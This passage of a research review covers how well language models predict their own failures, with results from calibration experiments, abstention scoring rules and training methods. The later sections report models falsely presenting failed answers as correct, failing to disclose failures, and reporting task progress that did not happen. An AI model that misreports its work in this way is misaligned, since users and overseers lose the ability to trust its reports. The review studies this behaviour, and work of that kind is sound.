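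Grading mistakes could also determine the result, because many recorded errors may be correct answers that the grader marked wrong. An outside predictor that resembles the grader could learn to predict these grading mistakes and so seem better than the base model at predicting the base model's errors.

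## Whether language models can tell which tasks they will fail

A second model with a long record of graded answers can predict a language model's errors about as well as the model itself can. But an agent deciding whether to start an expensive task may have only its own estimate of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues measured how good these estimates are before a task, whether they improve after a few failures, and whether they improve during a task. The newest models they tested were OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

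In one experiment, each model stated its chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks and attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but the more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than the weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and appeared to have higher AUROCs, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

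### Nine contracts

Another experiment tested whether models learn from failures shown in the prompt. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract had to write the program, earned $1 if it worked and lost $1 if it did not, and saw the result before the next offer. A model that declined earned nothing, lost nothing and did not find out whether it would have succeeded. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, so a model would average zero profit whether it accepted every contract or declined every one. A model that predicted its own successes and failures perfectly would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract.

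By the ninth offer, a model had seen at most eight results, about four of them failures. Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 stayed as confident as before, kept accepting most contracts and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, although their AUROCs improved only slightly.

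Profit can rise in this way because it depends on the threshold for accepting as well as on the ranking. With half of the tasks solvable,

average profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

A model that accepts every task earns ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, however well it ranks them. Suppose its AUROC is 0.70 and its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for solvable and unsolvable tasks. If it accepts only the half of the tasks in which it is most confident, it accepts about 64% of the solvable ones and 36% of the others, and earns about 14 cents per contract. This improvement comes from learning roughly how often it fails, since its ability to tell which tasks it will fail hasn't changed.

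A small loss of confidence was enough to cause this change. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational, given their stated confidence and some aversion to risk. For example, a model that accepts only when it is at least 75% confident will start declining if its typical confidence falls from 80% to 70%, even though 70% is still far too high. On average, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half of the time.

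This kind of learning depends on failures being common. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 92% chance of having no failures in its first eight results. If it still began declining half of the contracts at random, its average profit would fall from 98 cents to 49.

### Confidence during a task

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for their confidence after every step of 499 software tasks, each with a budget of 70 tool calls. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The AUROC was significantly higher after the task than at the first step for only four of the ten models.

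The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose at first and then fell below their starting values. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which improved the ranking, but their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly rose to a similar level. Reasoning models did no better than the others, or did worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues found even larger gaps between estimated and actual success on harder software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of them. The average estimate of its chance of success was 99% before the attempt, and 77% when a second agent built on the same model had seen the finished work. For the other two models, the average estimates after the attempt were 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

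They also showed the estimating agent the unfinished work at three points:

| Model | Success rate | Average confidence after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Opus 4.5's confidence fell as it worked, but it fell nearly as much on tasks the model succeeded at as on tasks it failed. By the last of the three points, the model had become underconfident and was no better at identifying failures.

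Asking the agent to look for bugs in the finished work, instead of asking whether it was correct, made the estimates less overconfident. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for right and wrong solutions. Rescaling its original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01 but did not help find the failures. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost more confidence on failed tasks, and their AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and from 0.51 to 0.57, respectively. With only 100 tasks, neither AUROC increase was statistically significant.

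### Small models, large models and robots

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared how confident small and large models were before attempting tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, and the other two have 9 billion parameters. A model's confidence cannot exceed 100%, so its overconfidence cannot exceed its failure rate. The last column of the table therefore shows the number of failures implied by each model's estimates divided by the actual number.

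| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Overconfidence | Predicted failures per 100 actual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 72.8% | 13 points | 52 |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55.1% | 22 points | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42.0% | 38 points | 34 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.3% | 15 points | 60 |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31.5% | 24 points | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 41 points | 48 |

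Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the small models are more overconfident, which is true when overconfidence is measured in percentage points. But Tmax-9B predicted about as large a share of its failures as GLM-5.2 did. It was more overconfident mainly because it failed more often.

All three models' estimates were less accurate than a constant forecast equal to the model's average success rate. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while the constant forecast would have scored about 0.20. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, while their constant forecasts would have scored about 0.25.

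Small models were also worse at recognising success. Suvarna and colleagues had each model choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task. Choosing at random would have been right 42.0% of the time, and choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have been right 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B itself reached 54.2%, Tmax-9B 55.4% and GLM-5.2 64.6%. A model can also predict that it will probably fail a task and then not recognise its failures. Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of solving one task at 18% and solved it once in 32 attempts, but afterwards rated 31 of those attempts as successful.

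The newest evidence comes from *EmbodiedMonitor*, published in November 2026, which tested eight models on 100 household tasks in which each model controlled a simulated body. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo v2.6 Pro. Most of the models failed more than half of the tasks. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the model drop an object.

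Late in a task, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and often missed setbacks. In one case, an agent dropped a piece of bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor. When a model changed its prediction of the final outcome after a false report of progress, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 points on average, while the accuracy of its predictions fell by 27.3 points.

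The models' confidence before a task still helped to tell right predictions of the outcome from wrong ones, with an AUROC ranging from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 in Kaddour and colleagues' in-advance tests. Newer models may be better at this, but the household tasks also ranged from waving a hand to chores with several steps, which makes it easier to tell hard tasks from easy ones. None of these experiments tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

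### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Overconfidence could persist partly because developers choose models by their accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

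When errors are rare, withholding doubtful answers can lower accuracy substantially. If the base model in the running example withholds the 585 answers flagged by the predictor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, it gives only 10 wrong answers. But its accuracy falls from 99.0% to 94.1%, which would make it look much worse on a leaderboard.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention costs nothing, guessing pays when p − (1 − p)L is positive, which means when

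p > L/(1 + L).

With an error penalty of L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In the example, withholding the flagged answers raises the score when L is above 5.5. Giving a reward of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty or the reward in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

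They also prove a link between making errors and recognising them. In their test, half of the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors, and a classifier accepts a statement if a pretrained language model gives it a high enough probability. If errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is roughly calibrated, its error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. So if the model is wrong 1% of the time, the classifier misjudges at most about 0.5% of the statements. But it may still fail to recognise the model's own errors, because it accepts any false statement to which the model gives a high probability, and those are the errors the model is most likely to make.

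Telling models the scoring rule does not ensure that they follow it. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but that at rewards of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

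Better self-knowledge alone would not have fixed this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. An owner can instead apply the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated P(True). This method beat the models' own decisions at a 50% threshold when Moon calibrated P(True) on the test questions themselves. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the models' own decisions at a 75% threshold.

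### Training a model to judge its own ability

If scoring rules and prompts are not enough, a developer can train a model to predict its success. But the same weights produce both the predictions and the answers, so the training may change the ability the model is learning to predict. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems, and training teaches it to recognise those 80 but leaves it able to solve only 10 of them. Its predictions match all the training labels but are now wrong for 70 problems. A model that could no longer solve any of the problems would predict its results perfectly if it always predicted failure.

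Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, therefore retested each model's ability after training. Before answering a question, the models had to choose whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers labelled each question by sampling five answers from the original model. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

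The experiments compared four kinds of training. Three were supervised, with the model learning to reproduce the correct decision alone, after an explanation it had written itself, or after an explanation written by a stronger model. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise. The table gives results on mathematics for two models. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is averaged over the two decisions.

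| Training | Qwen3-4B, F1 | Qwen3-4B, ability kept | OLMo2-7B, F1 | OLMo2-7B, ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.74 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.30 | 2% |
| Supervised, own explanation | 0.65 | 95% | 0.84 | 97% |
| Supervised, stronger model's explanation | 0.64 | 96% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.89 | 102% |

Training on decisions alone nearly destroyed both models' ability to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability and gave the best predictions in mathematics for all six models. In science its lead was smaller, and two of the supervised methods did better for the largest Qwen3 model (14 billion parameters).

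A result from Yang and colleagues shows that a model can predict how often it will fail without predicting on which problems. After supervised training with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself and was able to solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve the problem. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

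A separate probe avoids the problem because it doesn't change the base model's weights. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, a probe on the question scored an F1 of only about 0.70 on mathematics for the two smallest Qwen3 models, compared with about 0.85 for reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed did almost as well as reinforcement learning (0.78 compared with 0.80), but it requires five attempts at each problem before the model can decide whether to solve it.

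If failures were rare, a developer would have to give missed failures more weight, as with Farid and colleagues' failure predictors. Otherwise, a model that fails on 1% of questions would earn an average reward of 0.98 by never asking for help.

### Rewarding a safe alternative to failure

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a safe fallback during a task when they are too uncertain of success. The model receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and c, between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback, such as undoing its changes or replying "I don't know". In principle, it should then attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c.

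Standard reinforcement learning often fails to produce this behaviour. Suppose that early in training a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and c is 0.4. Falling back yields four times the average reward of trying, so the model soon falls back almost every time. It then makes too few attempts to learn from, because the size of each update shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes. In a maze task, two standard algorithms reached a 100% fallback rate within a few steps at c = 0.4. With one of them, the model stopped using the fallback at c = 0.1.

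Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of an error).

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. If the chance of success is 1%, the slope of its logarithm is 1/0.01 = 100, which cancels out the rarity of the successes, so the model keeps learning from them.

The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics problems, with an instruction in each prompt that set how cautious to be. On AIME, a high-school competition, the most cautious instruction (c = 0.8) lowered the error rate to 8.9%, from 79.1% with an instruction to always attempt an answer, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

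This is a large improvement, but the model still answered too often to maximize its reward. Its success rate had been at most 20.9%, so under the cautious instruction it was at most 17.8%, and at least a third of its answers were wrong. Its average reward at c = 0.8 was at most 0.76, whereas falling back every time would have earned 0.80.

Rewarding the fallback also improved success in the puzzle game Minesweeper. The model could finish the board, hit a mine, or stay safe until its turns ran out, which counted as falling back. Adding a reward of c = 0.5 for staying safe raised the share of boards it finished from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the share on which it hit a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept the model in positions where finishing was easier. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

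### Not knowing of an error and not reporting it

A model that gives no warning may have failed to detect that its work is wrong, or it may have detected this and not reported it. Most of the experiments above measure stated confidence, which depends on both detection and reporting. Barkan and colleagues found that stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, so the overconfidence of the models they tested showed in their decisions as well as their statements. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of nearly 100% partly reflect a tendency to avoid expressing uncertainty. Both Yang and colleagues and Arora and colleagues reward a model for acting on its uncertainty, so in their experiments a missing warning is better evidence that the model could not detect the error.

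In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model admits that it failed. The models had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to a target, and a program checked the result. The researchers first trained the models on examples that included admissions of failure, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

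Across 20 repetitions of this training with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of problems solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but disclosure ranged from 26% to 90%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought these models were similar. Depending on the run, the model falsely presented its answer as correct in 9% to 28% of failures. In the other undisclosed failures, it did not mention the outcome.

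Tiny differences in training had large effects on disclosure. Feng and colleagues restored the same half-trained model ten times and changed only the random sampling from then on. Disclosure ended up between 11% and 88%. In another test, they changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, and disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%.

They trace this to the reward, which does not depend on whether the model admits a failure and so does little to preserve that behaviour. They found a similar result with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When the training examples contained the phrase without a rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

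These experiments do not show whether a model that did not admit an error had detected it, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. But some of their results suggest that more evidence of failure would not be enough to make admissions consistent. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent, but adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent.

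One remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This made disclosure much more consistent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems. Another, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Joglekar and colleagues (2025), is to reward the report itself. If that reward depends only on the report's honesty, a model loses no reward by admitting a failure, though it can only admit failures it can detect. The results with the marker suggest that an explicit reward for honest reports would also make disclosure more consistent, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

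Measuring a disclosure rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points also takes about 100 failures. Feng and colleagues' models would fail about that many times in 200 problems, but a model that fails 1% of the time would need about 10,000 problems.
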